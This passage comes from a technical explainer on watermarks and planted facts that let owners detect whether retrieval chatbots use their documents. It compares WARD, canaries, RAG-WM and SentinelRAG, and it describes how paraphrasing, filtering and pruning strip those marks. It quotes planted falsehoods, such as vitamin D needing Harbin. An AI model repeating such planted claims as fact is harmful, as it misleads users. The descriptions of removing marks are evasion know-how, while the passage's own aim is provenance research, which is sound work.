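| Word sequences | match | match except around errors | match |
| Vectors and provider logs | match | match | match |
| Hidden characters | usually survive | lost | lost |
| Metadata in a file | lost | lost | stays in the file, but the hash no longer fits |
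| C2PA's invisible string | survives if the end of the text is included | lost | lost |

Puccetti points out that simple automated editing or scanning a printout can remove invisible credentials, even when nobody is trying to hide anything. For example, a typesetting program that makes every apostrophe curly would erase the Genius pattern from a song, but a fingerprint of the words would still match.

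## How can document owners tell whether a retrieval system uses their documents?

The publisher with three licensees can change its articles before handing them over. Afterwards, it sees only the suspected chatbot's answers, not which passages the search returned or which language model wrote them. A mark therefore helps only if the search finds the marked document, the model uses it, and some trace of the mark reaches the answer.

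Researchers have developed two kinds of mark for this. One is a watermark in the wording of the documents, which the owner looks for across many of the system's answers. The other is planted information that the owner later asks the system about.

### Asking without a mark

An owner who hasn't marked any documents can still try a membership-inference test, which checks whether a particular document is in a system's corpus. In *Ward*, Jovanović, Staab and colleagues (2024) compared their watermark with three such tests, the nearest alternatives, because no earlier method tested a whole collection. To judge a collection, they averaged the results for its documents and set a cut-off using training examples.

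In one test, the owner sends the system the opening of a document and measures how closely the reply resembles the document. In another, the owner asks the system whether the document is among the passages it retrieved. Jovanović and colleagues added a simple test in which the owner asks a question that only a reader of the document should be able to answer, and counts the document as present if the system gives any answer.

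These tests rely on a document's content, so they are less reliable when other documents contain the same information. If the publisher's article covers a merger that three newspapers also reported, a chatbot can answer questions about the merger without access to the article.

Jovanović and colleagues built a test collection, FARAD, to measure this effect. They started from articles about fictional people and events, which no model could have learned about in training. GPT-4o extracted five key facts and ten minor ones from each article. Four models then each wrote an article containing all five key facts and two of the minor ones. The corpus holds one article from each group of four in the easy version of the test and all four in the hard version.

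The question test was right every time in the easy version, but none of the three tests was reliable in the hard one. Liu, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *Who Stole Your Data?*, found the same with a similar collection of 12,000 articles. When several articles contained the same facts, the question test and the direct request both wrongly flagged every system that had not used the owner's documents.

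### Rewriting every document with a watermark

Jovanović and colleagues' own method, WARD, relies on the documents' wording instead. Before releasing each document, the owner has a language model with a green-list watermark rewrite it. In their main tests, the green list covered a quarter of the vocabulary and depended on a window of two tokens. The owner then writes one open-ended question about each document and sends it to the suspect system. If the search returns the marked document, the model is likely to reuse some of its phrases, and the answer will contain slightly more green tokens than usual.

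One answer rarely contains enough of them to prove anything, so the owner pools all the answers and tests them as a single text. To reach a z of 4, the green share of T tokens has to be at least

0.25 + 4 · √(0.25 · 0.75 / T)

That is 33.7% for a single 400-token answer but 25.9% for 100 such answers, less than one percentage point above the level expected in unmarked text.

In the pooled test, the owner has to count each repeated phrase only once across all the answers, for the same reason as within a single text. The owner also has to base the questions on the original documents, not the marked versions. Jovanović and colleagues found that questions based on marked text sharply increased false positives, presumably because the answers repeated green phrases from the questions.

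WARD's threat model is a provider that secretly adds the owner's whole collection to its corpus and lets outsiders only ask questions. In the experiments, the owner had 200 documents, in a corpus of 800 for the easy version and 3,000 for the hard one. The experiments covered three language models (GPT-3.5, Claude 3 Haiku and Llama 3.1 70B), each with two sets of instructions, with five runs of each combination. WARD gave the right verdict in all 60 runs with the owner's documents in the corpus and all 60 without them. At most 80 questions would have been enough, at a cost of under a dollar.

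The main runs assumed that the search always found the right document. All the verdicts were still correct with a real search, which found it 93.6% of the time.

Testing 60 systems that did not use the documents is not enough to establish a very low false positive rate. If the true rate were 5%, there would still be about a 5% chance of seeing no false alarms. The case for a lower rate rests on the statistical test, and the published p-values suggest that the test was slightly miscalibrated. At least three of the 60 runs had a p-value below 0.01, when fewer than one would be expected. The runs shared documents, so this could be a coincidence, but it also fits Dao and colleagues' finding that some keys with short windows flag too much unmarked text. Any miscalibration did not affect the results here, because the cut-off, a z of 4, corresponds to a p-value of about 0.00003. The lowest p-value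 for a system that did not use the documents was 0.0014, and the highest for a system that did was below one in a billion.

A bigger drawback for many owners is that WARD rewrites every document. Jovanović and colleagues report that the rewritten articles kept their meaning well and that GPT-4o rated their quality almost as highly as the originals'. But little of the original wording remains. Another group found that a collection rewritten with WARD scored only 0.13 on BLEU, a measure of shared word sequences on which identical texts score 1. Such changes may be acceptable for product descriptions, but not for poems, statutes or signed journalism.

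### Canary documents

That comparison comes from Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Dataset Protection via Watermarked Canaries in Retrieval-Augmented LLMs*. They leave the owner's documents untouched and add a few fictional ones, called canaries. To make a canary, they use a language model to record the topic, style and length of a real document, invent new entities to replace the real ones, and describe how the new entities are related. A watermarked model turns this outline into an article. A model then writes a question that only the canary can answer.

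The canary is easy to find because its content is fictional and nothing else in the corpus covers the same subject. As with WARD, the owner then looks for evidence in the wording by pooling the answers and counting green tokens. The green list is the same throughout the text, whereas WARD's depends on a window of preceding words, so a green word that the suspect's model copies still counts even if the model changes the words before it.

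Liu, Zhao and colleagues compared the two methods on a collection of medical documents, which they mixed into a corpus of about 8 million web documents. The table shows detection rates at a false positive rate of 1%.

| Questions asked | WARD | Canaries |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15% | 29% |
| 4 | 34% | 85% |
| 8 | 52% | 99% |
| 12 | 79% | 100% |

The difference was even larger on a collection of technical questions about the software Mathematica, where the wording leaves little room for a watermark. With eight questions, WARD detected 1.2% of cases, about what chance would produce at that false positive rate. Canaries reached 100% with ten, because the owner can write them as ordinary prose regardless of the rest of the collection. However, WARD may need 80 questions, far more than this comparison used.

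Kwok and colleagues later tested both methods against their own and got weaker results. The canaries' pooled z was 5.9 on a financial collection but only 0.85 on the web collection MS MARCO, which is too low to count as evidence. WARD reached 3.4 and 4.0 on the two collections they tried, around or below the cut-off its developers had used. Kwok and colleagues marked the canaries with a much smaller model than the original one, which may explain part of the difference.

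With a fixed green list, each common word is either always green or always red, so the bad-key problem that Dao and colleagues found with one-token windows is probably at least as serious here. An owner should try the questions on systems without the canaries before trusting the green count.

### Planting false facts about real things

If a canary's content is fictional, the owner could check whether the suspect system's answers contain the fiction. Planted facts work this way, and they require neither long answers nor watermarked wording because the owner only has to recognise a statement.

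Lv, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *RAG-WM*, plant false relations between real entities. A language model first extracts entities and relations from a sample of the owner's documents. The owner keeps the common ones, which in their tests meant 100 entities and 20 relations. A keyed hash, which turns any input into a number that only the holder of the key can compute, then makes the selection:

position of the next entity = hash(key, current entity) mod 100

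position of the relation = hash(key, first entity, second entity) mod 20

where "mod" means the remainder after division. One of their examples links Harry Potter to *Pirates of the Caribbean* by the relation "include".

For each of 50 such facts, a model writes up to five texts of about 30 words each. Lv and colleagues test these on their own retrieval system and discard any text whose relation does not appear in the system's answer. They attach the rest to the most closely related documents in the corpus, which makes the texts easier to retrieve and harder to separate from the real content.

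To test a suspect system, the owner picks 30 of the facts and asks "What is the relationship between A and B?" for each. The question leaves out the relation, so the system has to supply it. An answer that contains the planted relation counts as a hit. Across five collections and four language models, Lv and colleagues got 17 to 27 hits out of 30 from systems with the marked corpus, and none from systems without it. The search had found the planted text for at least 90% of the questions, so most of the misses happened because the model left the relation out or worded it too vaguely.

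One objection to this method is that the owner fills its own product with falsehoods. Honest users also ask about Harry Potter and vitamin D, and the search may give them the planted text. When Kwok and colleagues ran the method, it produced a document stating that vitamin D needs Harbin, a Chinese city, as a cofactor. A language model used as a judge rated 85% of the planted texts as implausible and 14% as likely to mislead someone into a harmful action.

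Lv and colleagues found that the marks did little harm, with marked and unmarked systems giving the same answer to about 98% of ordinary questions. Kwok and colleagues tested harder questions, which require combining several passages, and found that the share of correct answers fell from 49.4% to 46.8% on one benchmark and from 28.4% to 26.0% on another. The harm also depends on how densely the owner plants the facts. With 50 planted facts in a corpus of 1,000 documents, the search returned different passages for over 80% of ordinary questions.

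### Inventing the entities too

SentinelRAG, by Kwok and colleagues, uses invented entities as well as invented relations. Given facts from the owner's documents, a language model makes up 500 new ones in the same style. The owner ranks these with a key, and the top 50 become short passages that imitate the surrounding documents. One passage describes the "Cognate-Array Processor 7", a computer chip that does not exist, and the owner probes the system by asking which manufacturing process the chip's makers use. A second language model checks whether the answer agrees with the planted fact.

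Honest users have no reason to ask about a chip that does not exist, so the system should rarely retrieve the passage. On the two benchmarks where false facts about real entities had lowered the scores, SentinelRAG reduced one score from 49.4% to 49.0% and left the other at 28.4%. In the corpus of 1,000 documents, it changed the search results for about 10% of ordinary questions.

The same isolation could make the passage hard to find, even for the owner. An embedding model has never seen the invented name and has to place it among millions of real ones. Kwok and colleagues sent 50 probes to systems with the marked corpus and got these results:

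| Collection | Documents | Hits, real entities | Hits, invented entities |
|---|---|---|---|
| FiQA (finance) | 2,944 | 50 | 49 |
| NFCorpus (medicine) | 3,633 | 45 | 47 |
| HotpotQA (Wikipedia) | 5.2 million | 50 | 46 |
| MS MARCO (web) | 8.8 million | 48 | 39 |

On the largest collection, the system failed to return about one in five invented facts. Part of the difference in hits between the two methods may be due to the older one planting up to five texts per fact. But 39 hits on invented facts were far stronger evidence than 48 hits on false facts about real entities, because a system without the marked corpus almost never returns an invented fact by chance. Four probes were enough to identify a system with the marked corpus more than 99% of the time.

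Invented facts can also do harm. Kwok and colleagues did not check systematically that the inventions match nothing real, and ordinary questions could easily bring up some of their examples. One medical passage says that "therapeutic agent Q" improved certain measures of brain function. The probe question is what improved those measures, without naming the agent, which a doctor could easily ask. The judge rated 6% of the invented texts potentially harmful, often because they put real clinical terms into made-up contexts. For collections of program code, the planted facts include fake parameters and false notices that a function is outdated, which a programmer might act on. An owner of medical, legal or technical documents would be wise to have an expert read all 50 passages, which is a manageable job.

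### Two layers, and images

Liu, Cui and colleagues combine the two kinds of mark. They first add facts to each document that are related to its subject but come from elsewhere, choosing ones that fit in naturally and are still distinctive. A model with a green-list watermark then rewrites the result. The owner asks the retrieval system questions that require the added facts and runs two tests on the answers, counting how many are correct and how many green tokens they contain. Either test alone is enough to decide whether the system uses the documents.

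In tests with four language models, the method gave the right verdict every time, whether or not other documents shared the same facts. WARD did too, so the second layer mainly helps if someone tries to remove the first. It can also increase false positives. If each test has a false positive rate of 0.5%, accepting a positive result from either one can raise the combined rate to nearly 1%. GPT-4.1 rated the marked documents 8.57 out of 10, compared with 8.87 for the originals, and most of the drop came from the watermark rather than the added facts.

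The added facts were weak evidence on their own. Systems with the marked documents answered about 88% of the questions, but systems without them still answered about 53%, probably because related facts are available elsewhere. Liu, Cui and colleagues print two cut-offs for this score, 0.86 and 0.88, and the second leaves no margin below the score of systems with the marked documents. Their formula gives a cut-off of about 0.62 for a chance rate of 53% and 200 questions, so the two groups of systems are easier to tell apart than the printed cut-offs suggest.

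Some retrieval systems also search images, so a mark placed in an image has to appear in a written answer. *Safeguarding Multimodal Knowledge Copyright in the RAG-as-a-Service Environment* (Chen, Lou and Wang, 2026) describes AQUA, which adds synthetic images to the collection. Some contain unusual acronyms, and others show objects in distinctive positions. A model can mention either feature in its answer when a question retrieves the image.

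*SARW* (2026) presents another way of hiding marks in text and reports detection accuracy above 90% in most configurations. The method checks for the marks in the retrieved passages, so it appears better suited to systems that show their sources than to chatbots that show only answers.

### What a hit is worth

Suppose the publisher sends the chatbot 20 probes and gets 8 hits. Whether this is evidence that the chatbot uses the corpus depends on p₀, the probability that a system without the corpus would produce a hit on any one probe. The binomial formula gives the probability that such a system would produce at least 8 hits, and this probability varies greatly with p₀.

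| Chance of a hit per probe | Hits expected by chance | p-value for 8 or more hits |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.2 | about one in 90 billion |
| 10% | 2 | 0.0004 |
| 30% | 6 | 0.23 |

To find p₀, the publisher has to put the same probes to systems that it knows do not hold the corpus, and judge the answers in the same way. It can't find p₀ from the chatbot's answers, because a correct guess looks the same as a retrieved fact.

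Lv and colleagues instead derived p₀ from the number of different relations in the corpus. They reasoned that a corpus has at least 100, so a system guessing at random would be right at most 1% of the time. At that rate, getting at least three hits in 30 probes has a p-value of about 0.003, so they treated three hits as proof. But the planted relations came from a list of only 20 common ones. A system that guessed evenly among those would be right 5% of the time and would get at least three hits in about one test out of five. Real models also don't guess evenly. For example, a model will often output "treats" as the relation between a drug and a disease.

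Kwok and colleagues measured the rate on systems without the marked corpus, using 200 probes each, and found that it varied widely for false facts about real entities.

| Model | FiQA | MS MARCO | NFCorpus | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 29% | 11% | 7% | 1% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 18.5% | 12% | 4% | 1.5% |
| Qwen-3-8B | 11.5% | 1.5% | 1.5% | 0% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 1.5% | 1% | 1.5% | 1% |

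At a hit rate of 11%, about two in three innocent systems would reach three hits in 30 probes. At 29%, almost all would. Lv and colleagues' own innocent systems produced no hits, including on three of these four collections, so the rate clearly depends on the models, the judge and the particular facts. That is a reason to measure it again for each set of planted facts.

Changing only the language model changes the rate for FiQA from as low as 1.5% to as high as 29%. The publisher does not know which model the chatbot uses, so it should test several models and assume the highest rate, as Kwok and colleagues did. The test systems should also hold other documents on the same subjects, because a system with no other financial documents would give a misleadingly low rate for a financial archive.

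Even 200 probes leave the rate uncertain. Two hits in 200 give an estimated rate of 1%, but a true rate of 3% would produce two or fewer hits about 6% of the time. Kwok and colleagues' assumption of 2% for invented entities is therefore reasonable, but the true rate could be higher. At 3%, two hits in four probes would still have a p-value of about 0.005, below their cut-off of 0.01.

The language model that judges the answers can make mistakes too. When Lv and colleagues had people check its decisions, their counts differed from the model's by up to three hits in 30. A difference that small doesn't matter for a result of 20 hits, but it could decide a borderline case, so the publisher should read the answers itself before accusing anyone.

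Each probe must also test a different planted fact. If ten probes tested the same fact, one coincidence could produce ten hits, which the formula would count as independent. The number of planted facts therefore limits the number of useful probes. For a chance rate of 2% and a cut-off of 0.01, Kwok and colleagues calculate that the owner needs three hits in 20 probes, five in 50 or ten in 200.

The owner needs more planted facts if the suspect may have copied only part of the collection. With 50 facts spread evenly, someone who takes a fifth of the documents gets ten of them on average. Kwok and colleagues put the chance of getting at least five at 97% for someone who takes a fifth and 56% for someone who takes a tenth. Those figures assume that every copied fact produces a hit. If only 78% produce one, as on MS MARCO, the chance of detecting the theft of a fifth of the collection falls to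 about 89%. The size of the collection hardly affects this calculation, so for the same share copied, an archive of 10 million documents needs no more planted facts than one of 100,000.

A publisher without a particular suspect might send its probes to every chatbot in its field. With a cut-off of 0.01, it could expect up to one false accusation for every 100 systems that don't use its documents. A much stricter cut-off can prevent most of these, and it makes real use only slightly harder to detect when the planted facts have a low chance rate. At a chance rate of 2%, five hits in 20 probes give a p-value of about 0.00004.

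## What happens to a mark between the stored document and the answer?

Suppose the publisher puts four marks in an article about computer chips. The spaces hold a hidden code, the file has signed metadata, a green-list model has rewritten the text, and one sentence gives the manufacturing process of the invented Cognate-Array Processor 7. The article ends up in a chatbot's corpus. Kwok and colleagues write the chance that a probe succeeds as a product:

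P(hit) = P(present) · P(retrieved) · P(repeated) · P(recognised)

The mark has to be in the part of the archive that the operator copied. The search has to return it, the model has to repeat it in the answer, and the owner's checking software has to recognise it there.

### Loading and cutting

The hidden code and the metadata are unlikely to survive the first step, because software that extracts clean text drops the file's metadata and often the unusual characters. The watermarked wording and the invented chip remain because they are part of the text.

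The software then cuts the article into passages. An article of 2,000 tokens becomes about five passages of 400, and a question may retrieve only one. An exact hash of the article matches none of them. The watermark is equally dense in every passage, but each passage holds less evidence than the whole article. If 35% of the tokens are green where chance would give 25%, the whole article has a z-score of 10.3 and a single passage has a z-score of 4.6. The publisher also can't test the retrieved passage directly, only the answers that draw on it.

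Cutting can also separate a planted fact from its subject. If one passage ends with the chip's name and the next begins "It uses the CFET-38 process", the second passage no longer shows what "it" is. Overlap between neighbouring passages makes this less likely, and the publisher can avoid the problem by putting the name and the fact in the same sentence.

### Search and mixing

A planted fact appears in an answer only if someone asks about it, whereas the answer to any question that retrieves the article may include some of its watermarked phrases.

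Kwok and colleagues tested how much the search affected hit rates for invented facts. On the medical collection NFCorpus, 88% of probes produced a hit even when the system gave the model only the best passage, and the rate stayed high with up to 50 passages. Four search methods, including plain keyword search, all had hit rates of 94% or more, but for that comparison they cut the two largest collections to 1,000 documents. On the full MS MARCO collection, the hit rate was only 78%.

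The model usually receives several passages, most of them from other sources. This barely affects the invented chip, since no other passage mentions it, but it dilutes the watermark. Let c be the share of the answers' tokens that the model copies from marked text along with the preceding tokens in their windows. Let g be the green share among those copied tokens, and γ the share expected by chance. The publisher then needs about

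T = 16 · γ(1 − γ) / (c² · (g − γ)²)

tokens of answers to reach a z of 4. With γ at 25%, g at 60% and c at 10%, this is about 2,450 tokens, or 12 answers of 200 tokens each. If c is only 2%, the publisher needs about 61,000 tokens, or 300 answers.

### Rewriting

With a window of two tokens, a copied green token counts only if the model also kept the two tokens before it. A copied run of nine tokens therefore contains seven that can count, or five if the window is four tokens long. When Jovanović and colleagues lengthened WARD's window from two tokens to four, its accuracy on the hard version of their test fell from 100% to 80%.

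WARD still worked when Jovanović and colleagues told the models not to reproduce sources word for word and to refuse questions about the retrieved text. In the hard version, the p-value of the weakest result rose from about 10⁻⁵¹ to 10⁻²⁵ for Claude 3 Haiku and from about 10⁻¹⁵ to 10⁻⁹ for GPT-3.5, both still far below the cut-off. WARD was also correct every time when the researchers blocked any run of ten tokens that matched a retrieved document, probably because shorter matching runs were still possible.

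Deliberate rewriting can prevent WARD from detecting marked documents. Liu, Cui and colleagues had a model completely rewrite the retrieved articles and avoid their original words. They tested four language models, with ten runs per model and marked documents in the corpus. WARD detected the marked documents in four runs with Claude 3.5 and in none with the other three models. Detection using facts they had added to the documents succeeded in all ten runs with every model.

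Kwok and colleagues found much the same when they rewrote text with a paraphrasing model or translated it into Chinese and back. The table gives z for the watermarks and hits out of 50 for the planted facts.

| Mark | Collection | Original | Paraphrased | Translated and back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WARD | NFCorpus | 3.4 | −0.4 | 0.5 |
| WARD | FiQA | 4.0 | −0.3 | 0.8 |
| Watermarked canaries | FiQA | 5.9 | −0.5 | 2.5 |
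| False facts about real entities | FiQA | 50 | 50 | 45 |
| False facts about real entities | MS MARCO | 48 | 48 | 43 |
| Invented entities | FiQA | 49 | 47 | 45 |
| Invented entities | MS MARCO | 39 | 26 | 28 |

Paraphrasing removed all usable evidence from the watermarks. The planted facts mostly survived, because a paraphrase that dropped them would also drop the information the operator wants. But invented entities lost a third of their hits on MS MARCO, while false facts about real entities lost none. Kwok and colleagues don't explain the difference, but an unfamiliar name may be easier to garble, and the older method plants more texts per fact. Even so, 26 hits on invented entities are overwhelming evidence when the chance rate is 2%.

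### Removing the marks on purpose

An operator who suspects planted facts can look for statements that seem out of place. Liu, Cui and colleagues had a model do this and told the system to avoid the suspicious documents. Testing for the planted facts alone then succeeded in only four of ten runs with GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.0, six with o3 and eight with Claude 3.5. Testing for the watermark in the wording still succeeded in all ten.

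Using both marks gave a perfect score against filtering and against rewriting, but Liu, Cui and colleagues tested only one attack at a time. An operator who both filtered and rewrote would probably erase most of the watermark and avoid many of the planted facts, so the perfect score doesn't show that the combination withstands both attacks together.

SentinelRAG's invented entries were harder to pick out by their style or position in the embedding space. The best of four automatic filters found 14% of them at a setting that would also delete 5% of real documents.

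Another approach is to delete documents that users never need. Kwok and colleagues ran all the questions that came with each collection and removed every document that never appeared among the top results. The publisher needs at least 5 of its 50 planted entries to remain after the deletion.

| Collection | Real documents lost, top 5 | Planted entries left | Real documents lost, top 100 | Planted entries left |
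|---|---|---|---|---|
| MS MARCO | 87% | 1 | 37% | 20 |
| HotpotQA | 96% | 0 | 68% | 11 |
| NFCorpus | 32% | 39 | 0.02% | 50 |
| FiQA | 60% | 3 | 12% | 26 |

Pruning looks very damaging here, partly because there were too few questions. MS MARCO came with about 510,000 questions for 8.8 million documents. Five results per question can cover at most 29% of the collection, so the operator had to lose at least 71% of it. A service with years of traffic would know much better which documents its users need, and might lose little by removing the rest.

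In the most efficient attack, Kwok and colleagues linked documents that mention the same named entities and deleted those with no connection to the documents that real questions had retrieved. This removed 35 of the 50 planted entries and only 2.9% of the real documents on HotpotQA, and 38 entries and 7.4% of the real documents on MS MARCO. They count the attack as a failure because at least 12 entries survived. But so few entries leave little margin if the operator copied only part of the archive or also used another filter.

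These results also cast doubt on a guarantee that Kwok and colleagues offer. They prove that an operator who leaves fewer than 5 of the 50 entries must lose at least a share

0.92 − δ

of the real documents. Here δ is the largest possible gap between the share of planted entries and the share of real documents that any rule using the same information would remove. They estimate δ at 0.03 for the name links on HotpotQA, which would mean a loss of at least 89%. The attack itself removed 70% of the planted entries and 2.9% of the real documents, a gap of 0.67. The proof is sound, but that estimate of δ cannot be right, and with a δ of 0.67 the guaranteed loss is only 25%.

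Instructions to the model had less effect. A prompt to leave out unverified information hardly changed the hit rate. A stricter prompt told the model to check everything against its own knowledge and refuse to answer if it could not. This prompt cut the hit rate to 62–88%, depending on the collection, but the model also refused 11–63% of ordinary questions.

An AI agent that ignored anything it could not confirm by web search did more damage to the marks. It left 0 to 15 hits out of 50 (none on HotpotQA), but rejected 42% to 72% of ordinary questions. Kwok and colleagues conclude that an operator can't filter out invented facts without also losing genuine private knowledge. But the rejection rate was highest on HotpotQA, whose facts come from Wikipedia and should be easy to confirm online. The agent was evidently poor at checking, and a better one might remove the marks while rejecting far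 fewer ordinary questions.

### Retrieval, training or someone else's copy

If the chatbot correctly names the invented chip's manufacturing process, the publisher's information has almost certainly reached it. The chatbot may have found the article in its own corpus, its language model may have learned the fact in training, or a web search may have found a site that had reposted the archive.

Watermarks can pass through training too. A model trained on marked text picks up a slight preference for the tokens the key favours, and researchers call such text radioactive. *Watermark Robustness and Radioactivity May Be at Odds in Federated Learning* (2025) defines data as α-radioactive if a statistical test rejects the null hypothesis that the model was not trained on the data, with a p-value below α.

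Sander and colleagues tested this with TextSeal, SynthID-Text and plain Gumbel-max. A 14-billion-parameter model wrote solutions to 5,000 mathematics problems under each watermark. After discarding wrong or unhelpful solutions, they trained a 3-billion-parameter model on the remaining 2,000 to 2,400. They fed it the same solutions one token at a time, recorded its most likely next token at each step, and scored those predictions with the key. All three watermarks had clearly carried over to the smaller model. For TextSeal, the p-value was about 10⁻⁸⁴, or 10⁻¹¹⁰ when they gave more weight to tokens with higher entropy.

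A test for radioactivity has to distinguish what the model learned in training from what it copies from its context. If a phrase occurs twice in a solution, the model can predict the second occurrence from the first, whether or not it trained on marked text. Sander and colleagues therefore scored each window only at its first occurrence in a solution. Copying would be a much worse problem in a retrieval system, where the marked article may be in the model's context as it answers, so anyone running the test should switch retrieval off.

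A model with no exposure to the marked text can also test positive. *How Good is Post-Hoc Watermarking With Language Model Rephrasing?* (2025) warns that a model whose language resembles that of the watermarking model may predict green tokens more often than chance because of a selection bias in the marked text. Running the test on similar models without that exposure is therefore a useful check. Sander and colleagues also trained a model on unmarked solutions for comparison.

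The publisher could not use this test on an ordinary chatbot, because it requires the model's prediction at every position in a chosen text. Sander and colleagues' training sets also consisted entirely of marked text. Jovanović and colleagues cite earlier work in which marked text had to make up 10% of the fine-tuning data before it was detectable from answers alone. Retrieval has no such threshold, since a single article can shape an answer however large the corpus is. So if the publisher's archive would be a tiny part of any training set, a watermark in the chatbot's answers suggests retrieval. Planted facts are weaker evidence of retrieval, because a model may memorise a fact that appears many times in its training data.

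Timing can help show whether a chatbot looked up a planted fact or learned it in training. If the publisher planted the fact after the model's training data ended, the model cannot have learned it in its original training, though it could have learned it in later fine-tuning. If the publisher doesn't know which model the chatbot uses, it could instead change the fact every few weeks, say from CFET-38 to CFET-41. A chatbot that gives the new answer within days is almost certainly looking it up. One that keeps giving the old answer may have learned it in training or may be using an outdated copy.

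To rule out other copies as the source, the publisher can plant a fact only in one licensee's copy, and not on its own website. It should also search the web for the invented name before probing. If the chatbot then repeats the planted fact, the publisher knows that the information came from that copy, but not whether the licensee runs the chatbot or leaked the archive on purpose. Genius had the same difficulty showing how its lyrics reached LyricFind.

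### Why finding nothing proves little

Suppose an operator copied a fifth of the archive. The search returns a planted entry 80% of the time if it is there, the model repeats it 90% of the time, and the checking software recognises it 95% of the time. The chance of a hit is then

0.2 · 0.8 · 0.9 · 0.95 ≈ 0.14

per probe. With 20 probes and a requirement of three hits, the publisher would miss this operator about 47% of the time. The cut-off of 0.01 limits false accusations, but it does not limit misses. Filtering can hide even a complete copy, as the fact-checking agent did on HotpotQA.

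The publisher can measure the last three probabilities on its own test systems, but it does not know how much of the archive the operator copied or what filters the operator uses. It can therefore make only a conditional claim, for example that an ordinary system holding the whole archive would have produced enough hits 99% of the time.

### Quoted and overlapping watermarks

A chatbot's answer can carry the watermark of a model that had no part in answering. Suppose one company's model wrote a report under the Gumbel-max rule, and another company's chatbot retrieves the report and quotes 150 tokens of it in a 400-token answer. If the quoted tokens have an average entropy of 0.8 (in natural logarithms), they raise the expected score by at least 77 points. The standard deviation for 400 tokens is 20, so the first company's detector would very probably flag the answer, even though that company's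 model wrote only the quoted tokens.

If the chatbot paraphrases the report and adds its own watermark, the two marks can interfere. The survey *Watermarking Techniques for Large Language Models* (2024) calls this watermark collision and notes that the stronger mark may hide the weaker one. In *Lost in Overlap*, Luo, Lin and colleagues (2024) measured the effect on texts of up to 128 tokens with green-list watermarks. The first model gave green-list tokens a bonus of 2, and a second model paraphrased the text while adding a watermark with a different key. The table shows detection rates at a false positive rate of 1%.

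| Treatment | First watermark | Second watermark |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.9% | – |
| Paraphrase without a watermark | 71.7% | – |
| Paraphrase with a bonus of 2 | 52.8% | 19.8% |
| Paraphrase with a bonus of 5 | 4.1% | 97.4% |

The last row exaggerates the practical risk, because a bonus of 5 badly distorts the text. Perplexity, a measure of how unexpected the words are to a language model, rose from 7.0 for the unmarked paraphrase to 15.7, although Luo and colleagues write that collisions mostly leave quality intact.

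They also propose using the second column to detect hidden watermarks. If a new watermark is hard to add and comes out weak, that would suggest the text already has one. But a paraphraser has less choice of words than a model writing freely, so the new watermark would be harder to add even if the text had no watermark. The proposal needs a comparison with paraphrases of unmarked text.

Luo and colleagues tested only watermarks that add to the logits. The watermarks that Google, Anthropic and OpenAI use are distortion-free, so they should weaken an earlier watermark about as much as an unmarked paraphrase would, though nobody seems to have checked this for corpus watermarks such as WARD. The effect of a second watermark matters because chatbots in the EU now have to mark their own answers. Planted facts avoid the problem because a second watermark changes the wording but not the fact itself,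 such as a chip's manufacturing process.

### Which passage supports which sentence?

WARD produces one result for a whole archive, because all the articles share a key. Giving each article its own key would in principle reveal which one the chatbot had used. But if the model copies 10% of its tokens from marked text, as assumed earlier, the publisher would need about 2,450 tokens of answers for every article. Testing thousands of keys would also require a much stricter cut-off, and therefore even more text.

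A planted fact identifies only the passage that contains it. Finding the invented chip in the chatbot's answer is not evidence that the publisher's articles also supported the next sentence, which is about a real chip. Some sentences have no single source. The 25% revenue growth in the earlier example, for instance, was calculated from two passages.

The operator can know much more than the publisher. For each question, its software can log which passages the search returned, in what order and from which version of which document, along with the answer and any citations. When a probe fails, the operator can use this log to tell whether the search missed the passage or the model left the fact out, while the publisher sees only that the probe failed. Chen and colleagues, who hide marks in images, run the system themselves, which lets them report how often the answer contains the mark when the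 search has returned the marked image.

A complete log shows that a passage was available to the model, but not that the model relied on it, since the same information may have been in another passage or in the training data. A citation is stronger evidence only if someone checks that the passage supports the sentence, because models can cite the wrong source. The operator can also test whether the model relied on the passage by removing it and asking the question again several times. If the statement disappears, the passage was probably its source.

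The publisher can do none of this from outside, and the operator may not keep a log or may delete it. If a court or an auditor obtains a log, the publisher's record of its probes becomes useful, because the time and wording of each question identify the log entries to examine.

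## Can a mark show which user or which copy a text came from?

The publisher needs to put a different mark in each licensee's copy of its archive to find out which of the three supplied the chatbot. Likewise, a company that runs a language model needs a different mark for each user to tell which account produced a text.

The detector for an ordinary watermark shows only whether the mark is present. A multi-bit watermark also carries a number, such as an account number or the serial number of a copy. A number with k bits can identify 2ᵏ users, so 20 bits are enough for about a million users and 30 bits for about a billion. The detector has to recover every bit, because one wrong bit gives a different user's number.

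### One key for each user

The simplest method gives every user a separate key. The detector tests a text with all the keys and names the user whose key fits best. If each test has a false positive rate of p, the chance that an unmarked text matches at least one of M keys is

P = 1 − (1 − p)ᴹ

If an unmarked text is tested against a million keys, each with a false-match rate of one in a million, it produces one false match on average, and the chance of at least one is 63%. To keep that chance at 1%, each test needs a false-match rate of about one in 100 million. For a Gumbel-max watermark in 200 tokens, this raises the cut-off from 234 points for one key to about 290 for a million. If every token has half a bit of entropy, the guaranteed average score of a marked text reaches the cut-off for one key at about 120 tokens and the cut-off for a million keys at about 720.

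*Three Bricks to Consolidate Watermarks for Large Language Models* (2023) tested this method on texts averaging 149 tokens. The experiment simulated 1,000 users and then added keys for users who had written nothing. With 100,000 users and an overall false positive rate of one in a million, the detector named the right user for about half of the unedited texts. Each tenfold increase in users lowered that share by about five percentage points. In every failure, the detector left the text unflagged rather than naming the wrong user.

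*Multi-use LLM Watermarking and the False Detection Problem* (Fu and Russell, 2025) shows that using the same marks to detect watermarked text and identify its user can produce more false positives as the number of user keys grows. In its tests, the false positive rate rose from 18% with 20 keys to 30% with 2,000. A provider could prevent the rise with a stricter cut-off, but would then miss more marked text. Fu and Russell instead use half the tokens for a mark that is the same for everyone and the other half for the user's key. With 1,000 keys, this cut the false positive rate from 23% to 11%, which is still far too high for accusing anyone, and lowered the share of texts with an entirely correct verdict, including the user, from 75% to 72%.

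### Writing the number into the text

Testing a key for every user is also slow. In *Watermarking Language Models for Many Adaptive Users*, Cohen, Hoover and Schoenbach (2024) propose two keys for each bit of a user's number, one for a 0 and one for a 1. A 20-bit number needs only 40 keys, and the software marks the text with the 20 that match the user's number.

Another approach, which *HiMark* (2026) calls position allocation, assigns each token to one bit of the number. The software favours the green list if that bit is 1 and the red list if it is 0. The detector counts each token as a vote on its bit. With 20 bits in 200 tokens, each bit gets only about ten votes, so mistakes are common. Even if each bit is right 97% of the time, all 20 are right only about 54% of the time.

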